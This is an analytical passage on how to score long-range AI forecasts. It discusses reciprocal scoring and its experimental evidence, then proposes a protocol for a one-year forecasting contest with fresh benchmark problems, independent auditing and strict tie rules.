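None of these methods can score a forecast for 2040 until 2040. Karger and colleagues propose "reciprocal scoring" for questions like this. The organizers recruit people with strong forecasting records, split them into two separate groups, and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

The method is meant to work because the truth is the obvious answer for careful strangers to agree on, but they could also agree on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, nobody could gain by changing their answer alone. Only the 500 million outcome is stable if everyone knows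 that at least one of them will do the serious modeling whatever the others do, and expects serious modeling to lead to the same answer.

Karger and colleagues also give a mathematical version. Let *α* be how much a forecaster cares about the truth and *π* how much the organizers pay for agreement. Her best forecast is

(*α* × her estimate of the truth + *π* × her estimate of the others' average) / (*α* + *π*).

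In their model, each forecaster's information is noisy but unbiased, so she expects the others' average to match her own estimate and reports that estimate. If she thinks the others are biased, the payment gives her a reason to shift her forecast toward theirs. Suppose she believes there is an 80% chance that AI will reach some milestone by 2040, expects the others to say 30%, and *π* is three times *α*. Her best forecast is then (80 + 3 × 30)/4, or 42.5%.

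Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement with skilled forecasters, which is a serious problem for AI forecasts because skilled forecasters have made the same large errors about AI. To score well under this scheme, someone in the 2022 tournament who expected AI to win Olympiad gold by 2025 would have had to give that outcome a very low probability, as the superforecasters did.

The method also discourages people from using private information. Karger and colleagues answer that in a large group, somebody else will probably find the same fact. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This argument holds for an obscure newspaper article but not for an unreleased model that only a company's employees have seen. Karger and colleagues also recommend that organizers keep the groups' membership anonymous, so that friends in different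 groups can't coordinate their answers.

The experiment tested only short-range forecasts. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win $100 for accuracy, a second for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a control group only by luck. The main measure was the squared error of each person's median forecast, in standardized units where lower is better. The typical scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.40), but the margins of error allow for a true difference of roughly 0.14 in either direction.

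On a second measure, which used five percentiles for each question, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (*p* = 0.03). But this measure was not a proper score. It added up the squared distances between the outcome and all five percentiles, which penalizes people for stating any uncertainty. In Karger and colleagues' example, someone gives 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees as percentiles for a temperature that turns out to be 75. The penalty is 1,125, but it would have been 125 if they had answered 80 five times. The result is weak evidence about which group judged its uncertainty better.

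In a second study, two teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Their estimates converged, but because the method rewards agreement, this is weak evidence of accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend reciprocal scoring for long-range scenarios, which can't be scored directly. It may encourage forecasters to work harder on such questions, but it can't show who is right.

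### A protocol for a one-year contest

These methods can be combined, because each addresses a different problem. A contest for 2027 might work as follows:

1. **Closing date.** Entries close for everyone on January 31, 2027. Entrants must confirm or revise their forecasts in the final week, so that nobody competes with an answer from before a major announcement.
2. **Pace.** Entrants give probabilities for three ranges of progress on a frozen capability scale. The organizers set the ranges so that the baseline gives each a one-third chance, and they use the log score.
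3. **Outcomes.** There are six groups of questions: software, mathematics, natural science, images, computer use and office work. Each group asks for the best score of any system and the best score of an open-weight system. Entrants give the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for each range of progress, and the organizers use the pinball loss for the range that occurs.
4. **Baseline.** On the closing date, the organizers publish the forecasts of a fixed trend rule and the code that produced them.
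5. **Test.** In January 2028, an independent body writes 200 new problems for each group. It runs them, without internet access, on systems that companies had released by the end of 2027.

Under this timetable, the problems come after the forecasts and the models, so no forecaster can have seen them and no model can have been trained on them. With 200 problems, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. Most of the work would be writing and checking 1,200 problems.

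The independent body should not enter the contest or take money from AI companies, and it should make its rulings before it sees any forecasts. It would also have to fix the number of tries and the budget for each problem in advance. *Benchmark Contamination* finds that only 13% of the documents it examined report how much effort testers put into getting the best performance from a model. Such rules can be quite specific. In *SWE-bench Verified*, for example, Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems, which hardly changes the scores, and makes a model submit its work once it exceeds a set amount of text.

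A second team should audit the problems and remove the faulty ones before any AI system takes the test. If more than a quarter of the problems in a group are faulty, the organizers should void the group. SWE-bench Pro and the original FrontierMath would have failed this check. The organizers should also void a group if its answers have leaked to a company. They should never void a question because scores came too close to 100%, since that would erase the results of forecasters who expected fast progress.

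The rule for ties should be stricter than DREAM's, because resampling questions can't account for what the questions have in common. Rankings can be unstable even when there are many questions. In *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests AI systems on forecasts about simulated worlds, changing the prompt moved individual models by up to 13 places. The organizers could count an entrant as tied with the baseline unless it beats the baseline in all six groups. If the groups are independent once the pace is known, an entrant who is no better than the baseline has a 1 in 64 chance of doing so.

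With 50 such entrants, the chance that at least one succeeds by luck is still about 55%, so the organizers should wait for a second year before attributing a success to skill. They should not rank entrants against one another, because even if all 50 were equally good, one entrant would beat the other in all six groups by chance in about 38 of the 1,225 possible pairs. They could award any prize money by lottery or in proportion to scores, which would remove most of the reward for gambling.

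After one year, the contest could support a claim that, given how fast AI progressed, an entrant forecast particular abilities better than a trend extrapolation did. It could also provide strong evidence against a forecaster who gave a very low probability to the pace that occurred. It would do little to separate two forecasters who gave that pace 70% and 40%, since the result would favor the first by only 1.75 to 1.

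It also would not support claims about later decades, since respondents who expected human-level AI early did about as well in the 2025 survey as those who expected it late. Organizers could still collect forecasts for 2035 or 2040 and publish them with the entrants' names, but they should not score them until those years arrive.
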